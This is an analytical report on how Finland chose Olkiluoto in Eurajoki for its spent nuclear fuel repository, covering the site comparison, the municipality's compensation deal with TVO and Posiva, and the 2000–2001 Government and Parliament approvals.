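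Choosing an inland site would have roughly doubled the amount of fuel to transport, which counted in Olkiluoto's favour. This is a weak safety argument, because STUK accepted that the fuel could travel safely to any of the sites, and Posiva's analysis found that ordinary traffic accidents posed a greater risk than radiation. Less transport mainly meant lower costs and fewer worried communities along the route.

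According to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*, all four sites would have been suitable, and local consent was highest in Eurajoki and Loviisa. Posiva chose Olkiluoto, in Eurajoki, because it had more land reserved for a repository than Loviisa, already held most of the fuel, and had roads, a harbour and other infrastructure from the power plant.

### The willing municipality or the best rock?

According to Ruokola, Posiva chose Olkiluoto mainly for reasons other than geology, because it saw no very significant difference in safety between the sites. By Posiva's assessment, then, Finland did not pass over much safer rock in favor of the most willing municipality.

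But willingness doesn't fully explain the choice of Eurajoki either. A lack of it counted heavily against Kuhmo and Äänekoski, but most residents of Loviisa were in favour, and the town's officials openly resented losing the competition. Loviisa also had an organised opposition, the Loviisa movement, which took credit for keeping the repository away. Judging by Hokkanen's list of local groups, Eurajoki had no comparable movement, so it was probably the safer choice for a company that needed a council's vote. Beyond that, practical advantages seem to have decided the choice.

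In its review, STUK found no geological reason to prefer another site to Olkiluoto. Olkiluoto's intact rock let slightly less water through than the average for the four sites. The hydraulic gradient, the pressure difference that drives groundwater, was also low, so water at disposal depth seemed to flow somewhat more slowly than elsewhere. But the groundwater was saline and became rapidly saltier with depth, and building below 600 metres might have needed demanding rock reinforcement. STUK thought both might limit how deep Posiva could build. On these data, Olkiluoto was roughly as good as the other three sites, and it may have been the best on water flow.

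Posiva's basis for calling the four sites a tie was weak. It relied on TILA-99, a 1999 safety assessment that calculated how radioactive substances might escape from a single canister. Because each site had only a few boreholes, the analysts used data that were broadly representative of all four and made deliberately pessimistic assumptions where they were unsure. This is a reasonable way to check whether a site is good enough, but a poor way to rank sites, because applying the same pessimistic assumptions everywhere hides differences between them. TILA-99 therefore showed that all four sites passed the same test, but not that they were equally good.

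Posiva and STUK could reply that the site only had to meet the safety requirements. The Government's 1999 safety rules required the geology to be favourable as a whole and barred any area with a feature substantially adverse to long-term safety, but they did not require sites to be ranked. The design also relies on several barriers so that safety doesn't depend on perfect rock. Searching for the best site would have taken far more drilling. Posiva's detailed programme called for at least ten boreholes at each site, some of them a kilometre deep, which would have meant at least 850 across all 85 areas.

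This is a good argument against searching the whole country, but a less convincing one against comparing the finalists more closely. STUK wrote that the research now had to continue underground, at the site that currently looked most suitable. Posiva estimated that an underground research shaft would cost 70 million marks (about €12 million), out of 4,290 million for the whole project. A second shaft, at Hästholmen for example, would have added less than 2%, though the research in it would have cost more. It would also have taken years and kept two municipalities waiting, and Posiva might still have had two good sites and no basis for choosing between them. Even so, the expense doesn't seem extravagant for a facility that has to work for 100,000 years.

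A choice at this stage could miss problems that only later research would reveal, as happened with the salty water. Around 2000, experts saw it as a possible advantage, because it suggested that the deep groundwater had hardly moved for a very long time. As they learned more about the bentonite clay around the canisters, they realised that very salty water could harm the clay if construction drew it up towards the repository, as Hartley and colleagues explain. Posiva had to deal with this in its construction licence application. In 2015 STUK accepted that Posiva had shown the site was suitable enough for that stage, though it still wanted less uncertainty about the barriers. By then Posiva had spent about a decade studying the rock at Olkiluoto from underground. It has never dug to repository depth at the other three sites, so nobody can say with much confidence whether one of them would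 have been better.

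## How did Eurajoki come to say yes?

For two decades Eurajoki officially opposed burying spent fuel in the municipality. The council dropped its opposition in December 1994 and voted for the repository just over five years later. In between, a few local politicians bargained with TVO and Posiva over an old manor house, an old people's home and the property tax on two reactors. *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo 2008) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Matti Kojo, a researcher at the University of Tampere with no stake in the project, worked from the minutes of the talks, which a court opened to researchers only in 2006.

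### The ban and its reversal

In 1973 the council approved TVO's plan for a nuclear plant on the condition that the spent fuel would not end up in Eurajoki's bedrock (Kojo 2013, *The Future of Consent Based Siting*). The condition hardly constrained TVO, because the company expected to send the fuel abroad for reprocessing. When TVO wanted to extend the plant in 1980, the municipality demanded and got a written promise that TVO would not dispose of its fuel there, according to *First of its Kind*, Kari's (2020) dissertation on Eurajoki. Opponents of disposal also got a sentence against it into the municipal report.

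Reprocessing turned out to be too expensive. In 1987 TVO informed the municipality by letter that it would study the bedrock at Olkiluoto, among other sites. The municipal board noted the letter and took no position. TVO legally needed only the landowner's permission, so the investigations went ahead while the ban was still in place. Palonen, of Posiva, describes the Finnish site selection as "consent-based" and credits long-standing local support. That description is generous for the early years, since Eurajoki, as Kojo points out, did not volunteer for the investigations and became a willing host only with the vote of January 2000.

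In 1993, as TVO was narrowing its list of sites, opponents persuaded the council to strengthen the ban. The council voted to commit itself to ensuring that "no final disposal of high-level nuclear waste take place in Eurajoki municipality". Councillors from the centre-right National Coalition Party opposed the ban. They called disposal a high-tech industry with no negative effects, and proposed that the municipality and TVO work out together what a repository would be worth to Eurajoki.

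The next year the supporters won. In December 1994 the council voted to remove the sentence, which left the municipality neutral.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *2nd FSC Workshop* (2002) reports the municipality's explanation, which council member Altti Lucander gave at the 2001 workshop in Turku. He said Eurajoki changed its position after Parliament banned the export and import of spent fuel in 1994. Kojo considers the ban the most important institutional change between the two votes.

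The law required the fuel to be buried somewhere in Finland, and local finances probably explain why Eurajoki agreed to take it. Until 1991 the municipality could tax TVO on a presumed business income. The State then replaced that tax with a property tax based on the value of the plant, which was a shock to Eurajoki's budget. Councillors had also been led to believe that the companies might put the repository just across the municipal border, a few hundred metres from the Olkiluoto site. The neighbouring municipality would then have collected the tax, even though the repository would have been right next to Eurajoki.

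TVO had its own reasons to want a settlement. Parliament had rejected a fifth reactor in September 1993, partly because nobody had solved the waste problem. In the mid-1990s the company began preparing another attempt, and in August 1995 it signed a cooperation agreement with the municipality. TVO promised to take the municipality's interests into account, and the agreement included the idea of compensating Eurajoki for proven costs that the company caused. In return, the municipality promised to make decisions about the company objectively, with sufficient expertise and without delay. The agreement did not commit Eurajoki to a repository, but it made the municipality and the company partners within two years of the sharpened ban.

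### The Vuojoki working party

The two sides already met in several groups. One, a liaison group, had discussed everything from fire services to taxation since the late 1970s, and another dealt with the bedrock investigations. In 1996 Posiva's managing director raised the question of siting the repository. In February 1997 the liaison group asked TVO's finance director and the municipal manager to prepare plans together.

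Vuojoki manor came into the discussion that summer. The municipality had used the Empire-style manor as an old people's home since 1936, and in April 1997 it had no plans to replace the home. By August the liaison group was discussing a replacement under the heading of nuclear waste management. Kojo concludes that the idea of using the manor for bargaining arose between April and August.

The Vuojoki working party started on 22 January 1998 and held 21 meetings by 24 January 2000, the day of the council's vote. It began with nine members: the municipal manager, four local politicians, two representatives of Posiva (including its managing director) and two of TVO. At first they talked only about the manor. The municipality wanted a new old people's home and thought the nuclear companies could use the manor. The companies replied that planning a new home was the municipality's job. They did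 not think the manor would make useful office space, but they were interested in a use for it that would improve everyone's image. The members agreed to inform the media "in a moderate way".

The talks turned to money in August 1998, when the municipality's representatives met without the companies and decided to ask the Social Democratic, Centre and National Coalition groups on the council for a mandate to seek compensation. They wanted the cost of a new home for the elderly and a moderate payment for 2000 to 2010, when the repository would still be in planning and would bring in no property tax. In September they added the cost of renovating the manor.

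Meanwhile the council was writing a new long-term strategy. In June the Social Democrats urged it to decide quickly whether to accept the repository, arguing that a positive attitude would help pay for health and social services. In December 1998 the council approved the *Olkiluoto Vision*, which welcomed both a repository and another reactor. The first negotiation over compensation took place on 15 January 1999.

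This may have weakened Eurajoki's bargaining position, since a municipality can get better terms if the developer doubts that it will consent. But the supporters were also worried about losing the deal. They argued that the fuel might stay in pools at the power plant or go to another municipality, and that Eurajoki would lose the repository's tax revenue either way. They also warned that the Government might take over the choice of site, which would leave the municipalities with nothing to bargain with. Kojo doubts this was likely and thinks the supporters used the warning mainly to win over other councillors.

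TVO then made the municipality's finances worse by appealing in early 1999 against the property tax it had paid on the reactors for 1993. It eventually won. The working party took up the tax question in February, and TVO's managing director began attending in person. Over the next weeks the members discussed a loan for an ice hockey stadium, new housing, and giving the local upper secondary school a focus on mathematics and science.

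The municipality made its strongest move in March, when it decided to petition the State for a higher property tax on the repository, and for a rule that this tax would not count when the State evened out revenue between municipalities. It wanted the State to deal with both requests before the council gave its opinion on the repository. TVO and Posiva objected strongly that this could delay their application and have unpredictable political consequences, and that it put the Vuojoki agreement at risk. The municipality still sent the petition at the end of March, but after comments from the companies it removed the draft's argument that the increased safety risks of disposal helped justify a higher tax. Kojo considers this concession a significant gain for the industry, because an official warning from the host municipality would have affected the public debate about safety.

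By the end of April 1999, Posiva and the municipality had a deal. The municipal board recommended it to the council on the condition that Posiva consider Eurajoki as the only site. The council approved the agreement on 3 May by 20 votes to 7. Posiva and the municipality signed it on 26 May, and that day Posiva applied for a decision in principle for Olkiluoto alone.

### What the rivalry with Loviisa did

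Eurajoki's demand to be the only site shows that it saw Loviisa, the other nuclear municipality, as a serious rival. Once Loviisa joined the search in 1997, the companies had an alternative if Eurajoki asked for too much.

Kojo thinks this kept the price down. He calls Eurajoki's demands moderate, and infers that its negotiators could not be sure of their position against the companies and the other candidates. Kari interprets this moderation as a sign of a good relationship, which the municipality did not want to strain by asking for more, although it could have. The two explanations could both be true, and the condensed minutes do not show how much each mattered. The timing fits Kojo's account, since the municipality first demanded compensation the year after Loviisa became a candidate.

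Loviisa gave the companies less leverage than it might seem, though. TVO, Posiva's majority owner, wanted a stable political setting in Eurajoki for future projects other than the repository. The companies were also in a hurry, and in the minutes their main worry about the petition to the State was the delay.

The rivalry was also about the next reactor. According to Kari, people in Eurajoki thought the repository would give them an advantage over other places if Finland built another reactor. The reactor may have been the greater attraction, since it would bring in far more tax than a repository.

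### The terms

Another dispute arose before the vote when TVO, having won its case over the 1993 tax, appealed against the tax for 1994 in late December 1999. Its managing director argued that the board and management could be held to account if they did not appeal. Eurajoki, already short of cash, would have to repay €1.19 million in March 2001. It demanded compensation for the full amount, in any form TVO chose, and wanted the terms settled before the council met on 24 January. TVO agreed to a set of separate deals but did not want any document to connect them with the property tax, because a company could not compensate a municipality for taxes that the law required.

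The full package, in Kojo's figures, converted to euros, was as follows.

| Item | From | Million € | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan for a new old people's home | Posiva | 6.39 | Compensation for hosting the repository |
| Addition to the same loan | Posiva | 0.50 | To offset the 1993 tax refund |
| Shareholder loan to the ice stadium company | TVO | 0.50 | To offset the 1993 tax refund |
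| Purchase of water areas near Olkiluoto | TVO | 0.84 | To offset the 1994 tax refund |
| Payments to a local business fund over five years | TVO | 0.25 | To offset the 1994 tax refund |
| Loan at three quarters of the Euribor rate | TVO | 2.35 | To ease the cash shortage |

These items add up to about €10.8 million, but calling that the price of Eurajoki's consent would be misleading. The municipality had to repay the last loan, so it gained only the interest it saved. If Euribor, the rate at which European banks lend to each other, stood at about 4%, the discount was worth roughly €24,000 a year. The water areas were sold. Through the items meant to offset the tax refunds, TVO mostly returned money it had just recovered from the municipality. TVO also agreed to pay for the local schools' time at the ice stadium, which may have covered the remaining €0.1 million or so of the €1.19 million.

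The main benefit was the old people's home. Posiva lent the municipality the money to build it and leased the manor, which the municipality was about to empty. The municipality repaid the loan out of Posiva's rent, so in effect Posiva paid for the home. The €6.39 million was a little over €1,000 for each of about 6,000 residents, and less than 1% of Posiva's cost estimate for the whole disposal project.

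The new home opened in 2003, and the manor's renovation began the next year. *Community Divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen 2010) puts the cost of the renovation at €4.3 million. Posiva paid about €2.6 million, the municipality paid €660,000, and the State and the European Union covered the rest. The manor reopened in November 2005 as a centre for business, tourism and culture. The municipality still owned it, and a foundation that Posiva had helped set up ran it. Posiva had also moved its headquarters to Eurajoki in 2002.

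### Property tax, then and now

The one-off payments were small compared with the taxes Eurajoki hoped to protect. Between 1984 and 1990 the municipality received €18.5 million in tax from TVO, about a third of its tax revenue. The later figures below are for property tax only.

| Period | Tax | Share of Eurajoki's tax revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984–1990 | All tax from TVO | About 33% |
| Early 2000s | Property tax | About 20% |
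| 2009 | Property tax | About 31% (€10 million of €32 million) |
| 2025 | Property tax | About 63% (€26.6 million of €42.1 million) |

The 2025 figures, from the municipality's accounts (Eurajoen kunta, *Tilinpäätös 2025*, 2026), cover homes, summer cottages and other businesses as well as nuclear facilities, though the nuclear facilities presumably account for most of the total. Part of the increase comes from the third reactor and part from a 2023 national reform, which moved health care from municipalities to regional authorities and cut municipal income tax to match, so property tax now makes up a larger share of the remaining revenue. Eurajoki also paid a net €4.1 million in 2025 into the system that evens out finances between municipalities.

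Even so, Eurajoki's bet paid off financially. In *How to Cope with Nuclear Power Plants and Final Disposal?* (2014), Vesa Jalonen, then president of Eurajoki's council, called the municipality one of the richest of Finland's roughly 300, with one of the lowest tax rates. In 2009, while TVO was building the third reactor, the municipality expected a surplus of about €12 million, nearly twice what Posiva had lent it for the old people's home.

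The repository contributes only a modest part of this. In 1999 Posiva estimated that the repository's property tax would peak in 2021 at about €1.8 million a year. By 2010 the estimate had risen to €3.5 million a year. So the tax case for a yes rested more on keeping TVO's goodwill and attracting another reactor than on the repository's own tax.

### The vote and the appeals

On 24 January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 for a favourable statement. The Vuojoki working party had drafted it, so Posiva and TVO had helped prepare the municipality's opinion on Posiva's application. The statement required that only nuclear waste produced in Finland go into the repository. According to Kari and colleagues, a second condition, compensation for the 1994 tax, was part of the negotiations but does not appear in the text.

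The margin was the same as in May 1999, so the final talks over tax apparently changed few minds on the council. Jalonen says the councillors followed their own opinions regardless of party. Kojo attributes the real power to a few leading politicians in the party groups, who decided to seek compensation and negotiated it. Both could be true, since councillors can vote freely on a package that a few colleagues put together.

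Supporters of the repository expected jobs, tax revenue and better services. They thought a municipality that had profited from nuclear power had a moral responsibility for the waste. They also trusted TVO to run its facilities well and STUK to stop anything unsafe. Lucander told the Turku workshop that the community had to decide whether to accept the repository and had to rely on STUK as its specialist adviser.

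The opponents' case is harder to reconstruct, because the working party's minutes record the views of people who were negotiating for a deal. Opponents could point out that TVO was asking the municipality to release it from a promise it had made in 1980. Some residents worried about Eurajoki's image. The municipality's own draft petition had mentioned increased safety risks, so even some people who favoured the project had doubts about safety. The ban on foreign waste in the council's statement addressed another common fear as far as a municipality could, but Parliament had written the import ban and could repeal it.

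Two appeals kept the council's statement from becoming legally valid until 17 November 2000. They went to the Administrative Court in February, and the dispute reached the Supreme Administrative Court in May. That court rejected the challenge in November, and the Government made its decision in December.

### Which explanation holds up?

People in the nuclear industry and the municipality mostly attribute Eurajoki's consent to experience and trust. In *Local Community Involvement*, Mayor Vesa Lakaniemi lists well-run reactors, an open dialogue with TVO since the 1970s, and the prospect of jobs and taxes. Jalonen gives similar reasons and adds that the Green Party has never existed in Eurajoki. At the Turku workshop, Veijo Ryhänen of Posiva pointed to the good record of the waste facilities already operating at Olkiluoto and Loviisa. Kojo thinks earlier accounts of this kind give too little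 weight to TVO's role, the municipality's economic dependence on the company, and the partnership between TVO and leading local politicians.

There is good evidence for familiarity as an explanation. In 1984 only 17% of Eurajoki's residents thought that nuclear waste could be buried safely in Finnish bedrock, and 60% thought it could not. By 1993, 39% held each view. These figures come from an industry survey, but Kari, an independent researcher, uses them too. Opinion had therefore shifted a long way before anyone offered compensation, despite the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Acceptance of a repository in Eurajoki itself rose from about 40% in 1992 to about 60% in 1999. Acceptance was also higher in the two municipalities with reactors than in the other two candidates, but reactors also bring taxes and wages, so that comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of money.

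Familiarity with the reactors also can't explain when the council changed its position. Residents grew used to them gradually, while the council went from a stricter ban to neutrality in about a year. The export ban, the tax reform and the threat of losing the repository to a neighbour all came around the time of that change.

Kari, Kojo and Litmanen sent questionnaires to 3,000 people in Eurajoki and the surrounding municipalities in June 2008 and got 606 replies. Kari uses the results to compare two theories of why remote communities accept nuclear waste. According to the "nuclear oasis" theory, they depend on the industry for money and jobs. According to the "industry awareness" theory, the industry has become part of their culture and identity. Kojo and Kari make the related argument that residents take pride in a nuclear identity.

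The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how strongly various opinions were associated with accepting a larger repository for TVO's and Fortum's fuel. Tau runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. These are some of the results for Eurajoki.

| Opinion | Association with acceptance |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear waste can be buried safely in Finnish bedrock | 0.66 |
| The repository makes me more satisfied with the area | 0.59 |
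| I trust Posiva's assessment of the risks | 0.58 |
| Eurajoki has a moral responsibility to accept the waste | 0.50 |
| I trust the authorities' assessment of the risks | 0.33 |
| The repository helps the local economy | 0.30 |
| The repository helps employment | 0.27 |

This seems at first to count against the nuclear oasis theory. Kari concludes that neither theory is enough, and that residents judged the repository by its effect on the community's overall well-being, including its economy.

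The survey is weaker evidence against the money explanation than the table suggests. About two thirds of residents thought the repository was good for jobs and the economy, presumably including many who opposed it. A belief that both sides share will be only weakly associated with acceptance, even if it matters a great deal to supporters. In the stronger associations, acceptance may be the cause rather than the effect, because someone who already likes the repository is more likely to say it makes Eurajoki a better place to live. Only a fifth of the people contacted replied, and they did so eight years after the vote. Above all, the survey covered residents, but councillors, who were responsible for a budget in trouble, cast the votes.

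Trust also explains only part of residents' acceptance. In 2008 they rated STUK the most reliable source of information, with 44% trusting it against 37% for Posiva, but their trust in Posiva predicted acceptance of the repository much better than their trust in the authorities did. Some residents evidently accepted a repository that they did not consider safe, since 42% accepted disposal at Olkiluoto while only 32% thought that it could be done safely in Finnish bedrock. More than half saw a substantial threat to the health of future generations.

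One reason may be that TVO's fuel was already in pools at Olkiluoto, and refusing the repository would not have removed it. In the survey, 43% agreed that Eurajoki had a moral responsibility to approve disposal because it had allowed the power plant, and 33% disagreed. The fuel's presence made refusal less attractive, but in the 1998 strategy debate supporters mentioned the pools mainly as a threat to tax revenue.

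Weak opposition is the least satisfying explanation. Ilkka Ruostetsaari, a political scientist at the University of Tampere, mentioned it at the Turku workshop as one factor behind the national decision, and Kari finds no major local activity against the project. But opponents were strong enough to get a written promise from TVO in 1980 and to win a council vote in 1993. They lost their majority in 1994, and their later weakness is partly a result of the shift that needs explaining.

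The most plausible account combines these factors. Kojo suggests that local trust in safety made it possible to negotiate over compensation. A council that thought the repository was dangerous would probably not have accepted it in exchange for an old people's home. Once most councillors considered it safe enough, pressure on the budget gave them a reason to agree, and competition from Loviisa gave them a reason to do so soon.

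The financial pressure had eased by the time of the next decisions, but the council still said yes. In December 2008 it approved a larger repository for a planned fourth reactor at Olkiluoto without a vote, with one member dissenting. In August 2009 it approved a further enlargement for a planned reactor at Loviisa by 22 votes to 4. It was much less welcoming to Fennovoima, a new company that hoped to use the repository, and complained in 2010 that nobody had consulted it early on. Residents made the same distinction in the 2008 survey, in which 42% accepted a larger repository for TVO and Fortum, but only 20% accepted one for other Finnish companies and 5% for foreign fuel.

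## What did the Government and Parliament approve in 2000 and 2001?

On 21 December 2000 the Government declared that a repository at Olkiluoto for the spent fuel of Finland's four existing reactors was in the overall interest of society. It capped the amount at about 4,000 tonnes of uranium, less than half of what Posiva had first requested. Parliament left the decision in force on 18 May 2001.

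### Why the Government said yes

Most of the Government's reasons were existing duties. The power companies had to dispose of their waste in Finland, and the ministry had made the 1983 timetable binding on both. The Government wrote in its decision that nothing had changed in energy policy, economics or safety that would justify altering the plan.

The Government also argued that, in fairness to later generations, the generation that used the electricity should deal with the waste, so that later ones would inherit neither a burden nor a duty to look after it. This is a good reason to prefer a repository to a store that needs guards and repairs, but a weaker reason for deciding in 2000, because the fuel had to cool for at least 20 years before burial and Posiva did not plan to bury any before 2020. On timing, the Government relied more on the argument that Finland had spent about 20 years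 preparing for disposal and might lose some of its expertise if the work was interrupted.

The Government considered two alternatives, reprocessing and transmutation (converting long-lived radioactive atoms into shorter-lived or stable ones). STUK had advised that neither would remove the need to bury some high-level waste, and that burial in bedrock involved the fewest safety uncertainties under Finnish conditions. The Government saw no other technically feasible method that complied with the Act. Storing the fuel under supervision for another few decades was feasible, and many critics wanted it, but it did not meet the Act's requirement for permanent disposal. The decision therefore contains little direct comparison between burying the fuel and waiting.

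The Government ended with a list of twelve considerations. Four were negative findings: no sign that the method was unfeasible, no sign that the site was unsuitable, no other feasible method, and no approved new reactors. The Government went further at one point, writing that "according to the current knowledge, the proposed final disposal concept is safe". STUK had been less confident, telling the ministry only that a favourable decision was justifiable at that stage.

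### What Posiva still had to show

The approval would expire unless Posiva applied for a construction licence within 15 years of Parliament's vote. Posiva applied in time, since it received the licence in November 2015, six months before the deadline.

The Government also named some safety problems that Posiva had to study for that licence, including how salty groundwater and the fuel's heat would affect the canisters and the filling material. The failure of one barrier, or a foreseeable geological change, must not endanger long-term safety. Posiva also had to compare the safety of different ways of transporting the fuel. Most of this was already in the law or in the Government's 1999 safety rules, so it mainly clarified Posiva's obligations.

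The Government's demands about reopening the repository were more specific. The 1999 rules already required a design that allowed reopening if better technology made this sensible. The Government now wanted detailed plans before any construction licence was granted, including the technique, the safety of the work and an up-to-date cost estimate. It added that making the canisters retrievable must not weaken long-term safety, which rules out, for example, sealing a tunnel badly to make it easier to enter.

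The cost estimate mattered because the State would take over responsibility for the fuel once the repository closed. Anyone who reopened it after that would have to remove the seals and filling from the shafts and tunnels, then treat the clay until the canister came loose. In its report on the decision, Finnish Parliament's *Talousvaliokunnan mietintö 6/2001 vp* (2001), the Commerce Committee said that anyone recovering the fuel for reuse should pay for the work. It left open who would pay if the fuel was recovered for safety reasons, which STUK considered very unlikely.

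The ministry also kept its power to set new principles for waste management. For instance, it could order the companies to follow the development of other methods and report whether burial still made sense. But the Government did not name any finding that would oblige it to stop. The conditions gave later officials the information and authority to decide whether to change course.

### From 9,000 tonnes to 4,000 and back to 6,500

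The political approval was narrow in the quantity of spent fuel it covered. Posiva's application of May 1999 had covered between 2,600 and 9,000 tonnes. The upper figure would apply if the four existing reactors ran for up to 60 years and Finland built two more and ran them for 60 years.

On 15 November 2000 TVO applied to build a fifth reactor. Eurajoki's favourable statement became legally valid on the 17th. On the 23rd Posiva wrote to the Government to drop the sixth reactor from its application, which lowered the maximum to 6,500 tonnes. Posiva also asked the Government to decide only on the 4,000 tonnes from the existing reactors and to postpone its decision on the other 2,500 until it decided on TVO's reactor. The Government agreed to both requests four weeks later.

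| Date | Step | Reactors covered | Maximum, tU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1999 | Posiva applies | Four existing, two new | 9,000 |
| November 2000 | Posiva narrows its application | Four existing, one new | 6,500 |
| December 2000 | Government approves part of it | Four existing | About 4,000 |
| January 2002 | Government approves the postponed part | Fifth reactor added | About 6,500 |
| May 2010 | Government approves a further extension | Olkiluoto 4 added | Probably about 9,000 |
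| June 2015 | Approval for Olkiluoto 4 runs out | Olkiluoto 4 removed | About 6,500 |
| October 2026 | Government grants the operating licence | See below | 6,500 |

Within the 4,000-tonne ceiling, Posiva could build only as much space as the existing reactors would need under their operating licences. The Finnish wording, which the Commerce Committee reproduced, refers to the licences in force at any given time. If the Government extended a reactor's licence, the permitted amount would therefore grow, up to the ceiling, without another vote in Parliament.

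The Government gave two reasons for not approving more. It thought that space for fuel nobody had yet decided to produce would not serve the purpose of Finnish law, which banned foreign waste. It also saw no need to hurry, because fuel spends decades in interim storage and Posiva could enlarge the repository in the meantime. The second reason is particularly good, because a small first approval has few drawbacks when there will be plenty of time to ask for more.

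The Government approved the postponed 2,500 tonnes on 17 January 2002, the same day it approved the fifth reactor. The approval for the fuel would lapse if the approval for the reactor did. Eurajoki's council did not vote again. According to the Finnish Parliament's Commerce Committee report on the extension, *Ekonomiutskottets betänkande 10/2002 rd* (2002), the Government held that the council's statement of January 2000 already covered the new reactor's fuel. This was a fair reading, since the council had voted on an application for up to 9,000 tonnes. Eurajoki had therefore agreed to the full amount at the start, although the Government and Parliament approved it in portions.

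Posiva then submitted new applications, and this time the council voted. Posiva applied in April 2008 for space for fuel from a planned fourth reactor at Olkiluoto, and in March 2009 for space for fuel from a third reactor at Loviisa (Kojo and Oksa, *The Second Repository for Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel in Finland*, 2014). Only the Olkiluoto application succeeded, and Parliament approved that extension by 159 votes to 35 (Finland Abroad, *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units*). If the fourth reactor needed about 2,500 tonnes of space, as each new reactor did in the 1999 application, the total returned to 9,000 tonnes. TVO never applied to build the reactor, so the reason for the extra space disappeared in 2015.

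The limits also affected Fennovoima, a new company that wanted to use the repository, because the approval had not given every Finnish producer a right to do so. Fennovoima argued that Finland had approved a single site for all of its spent fuel. The decision of 2000 gave this argument some support, because the Government had called it acceptable and justifiable to concentrate disposal in one place. Posiva replied that it served only its owners and that the bedrock at Olkiluoto did not have enough room. In 2010 Parliament asked the Government to press the companies towards a joint solution. According to Kojo and Oksa, the Government's terms also let Fennovoima plan its own repository, and in 2013 a working party recommended only further commercial talks.

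The 6,500 tonnes in the 2026 licence are the sum of the amounts approved in 2001 and 2002. This is odd because, by Multala's account, the licence covers fuel from only the four older reactors, for which the Government had approved about 4,000 tonnes. Those reactors may produce more spent fuel than planners expected in 2000. According to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland*, the Government has since allowed both Loviisa units to run until the end of 2050, when they will be about 70 years old. Even so, Posiva probably can't use the whole 6,500 tonnes without fuel from Olkiluoto 3.

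In all these rounds, the decision about the fuel followed the decision about the reactor. The caps kept Posiva from building space for fuel from unapproved reactors, but they did not hold back any reactor that the Government and Parliament wanted.

### What Parliament heard

Parliament sent the Government's decision to the Commerce Committee on 7 February 2001 and asked the Environment Committee for an opinion. Members of both committees visited Olkiluoto. The Environment Committee heard Greenpeace and the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation, as well as Posiva, STUK and officials from Eurajoki. The Commerce Committee, which wrote the report that Parliament voted on, heard no environmental organisation. Its local witnesses were Eurajoki's municipal manager and four members of the municipality's cooperation group with Posiva.

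The critics' objections and the replies to them are therefore mostly in Finnish Parliament's *Ympäristövaliokunnan lausunto 2/2001 vp* (2001), the Environment Committee's opinion. Some of the experts it heard wanted Finland to keep the fuel in supervised storage until somebody could show a safe method. The committee considered waiting worse and, unlike the Government, explained why at some length. It argued that stores on the surface are exposed to sabotage, social instability and natural disasters. The existing reactors had 20 to 40 years left, and nobody could be sure that Finland would still have nuclear companies to do the work and pay for it after that. It added that decision-makers rarely have complete knowledge, so the lack of it could not justify putting off every decision.

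The second of these arguments seems the strongest, because it depends only on the fact that companies disappear, not on predictions of wars or earthquakes. Finland's waste management fund, which held about 6.6 billion marks (€1.1 billion) at the end of 2000, gave some protection against this. But the companies could borrow back up to 75% of their share against security, and the Environment Committee complained that it had not received enough information to judge the financing.

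Critics also said it was too early to dig. They pointed to Sellafield in England, where the authorities had refused in 1997 to let the waste company Nirex build an underground laboratory, partly because the rock was complicated and partly because digging might damage it. The committee answered that Finland had compared sites for years before choosing one, and that surface studies could not rule out small unfavourable features in the rock. It added that building the repository would disturb the rock as much as the research tunnels would, so it was better to learn about the effects first. That is true, but it assumes that Finland would eventually build the repository at Olkiluoto. If the research had shown the site to be unsuitable, the damage would have been for nothing. The committee did ask for a thorough public review of the rock's original condition before any digging.

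The Environment Committee and the Commerce Committee gave Parliament different figures for the salt content of the groundwater. The Environment Committee put it at about 20 grams per litre at a depth of 500 metres and 70 grams at 700 metres. The Commerce Committee put it at 10 to 25 grams per litre between 400 and 700 metres, and wrote that the repository was designed for up to 35. The difference hardly mattered at the planned depth of 500 metres, but at 700 metres, which the application still allowed, the Environment Committee's figure was twice the design limit. Neither committee's text mentions the discrepancy.

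The hardest objection to answer concerned the next ice age. Critics feared that permafrost, the weight of the ice and earthquakes as the ice melted could break the canisters. The Environment Committee conceded that experts could not be certain the facility would withstand this. Its main reply was that the fuel would be far less dangerous by then. At burial the fuel would be 10,000 times as radioactive as natural uranium, but after 10,000 years only ten times. The committee wanted Posiva to study the matter further before applying for a construction licence.

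The committee accepted so many open questions because it regarded the approval as an "interim decision" that only moved the project into its next phase of research. The Commerce Committee reasoned similarly. It repeated STUK's warning that nobody had yet shown safety with the certainty a construction licence required, and on 3 May it recommended approval without dissent. This view of the decision was legally correct, but Parliament would never have another binding vote on this part of the repository.

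Both committees seem to have noticed the problem. At their suggestion, Parliament adopted a resolution that required the Government to report to it on new research and technology before granting a construction licence. Members could ask questions about the report, but it gave them no power to refuse the licence. The Government apparently did report, since the Finnish Parliament's *PTK 62/2015 vp* (2015) records a debate on disposal in the year the licence was granted.

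### The debate and the vote

The plenary debate began on 16 May 2001 and took two days. Leena Luhtanen, the Social Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, opened it and gave the committee's reasons. According to the unrevised transcript, Finnish Parliament's *PTK 60/2001 vp* (2001), one of them was that Eurajoki had supported the project "unanimously".

This was wrong, since Eurajoki's council had voted 20 to 7. Luhtanen added that the municipality's representatives had told the committee of very broad agreement, which may explain the mistake. The mistake probably did not change the result, because the law required only a majority. But Luhtanen called Eurajoki's support a significant reason for the committee's position, and members who relied on her speech would not have known that about a quarter of the council had voted against.

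Parliament voted on 18 May. The Finnish Parliament's official letter to the Government, *Riksdagens skrivelse 8/2001 rd* (2001), records the outcome and the resolution but not the vote count. Nuclear Engineering International reported 159 votes to 3, with 37 members absent and one abstaining, while NS Energy reported 149 to 3. The first set of figures adds up to Parliament's 200 seats, so 159 is very likely correct and 149 a misprint.

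### Did the repository clear the way for a fifth reactor?

The Government denied any link between the repository and new reactors. The text of the decision supports this denial, because the approval covered only fuel from the four existing reactors. The Environment Committee also stressed that the decision was neither for nor against more nuclear power.

Few observers found this convincing. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine not hostile to nuclear power, wrote in 2001 that the vote was certain to help pave the way for a fifth reactor. Any new reactor would need a Finnish repository, and supporters could now answer the objection about waste that had helped defeat the fifth reactor in 1993. Posiva's original application had included space for spent fuel from two new reactors, and TVO had applied for one of those reactors five weeks before the Government's decision. The companies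 were clearly planning the reactor and the repository together, whatever ministers intended.

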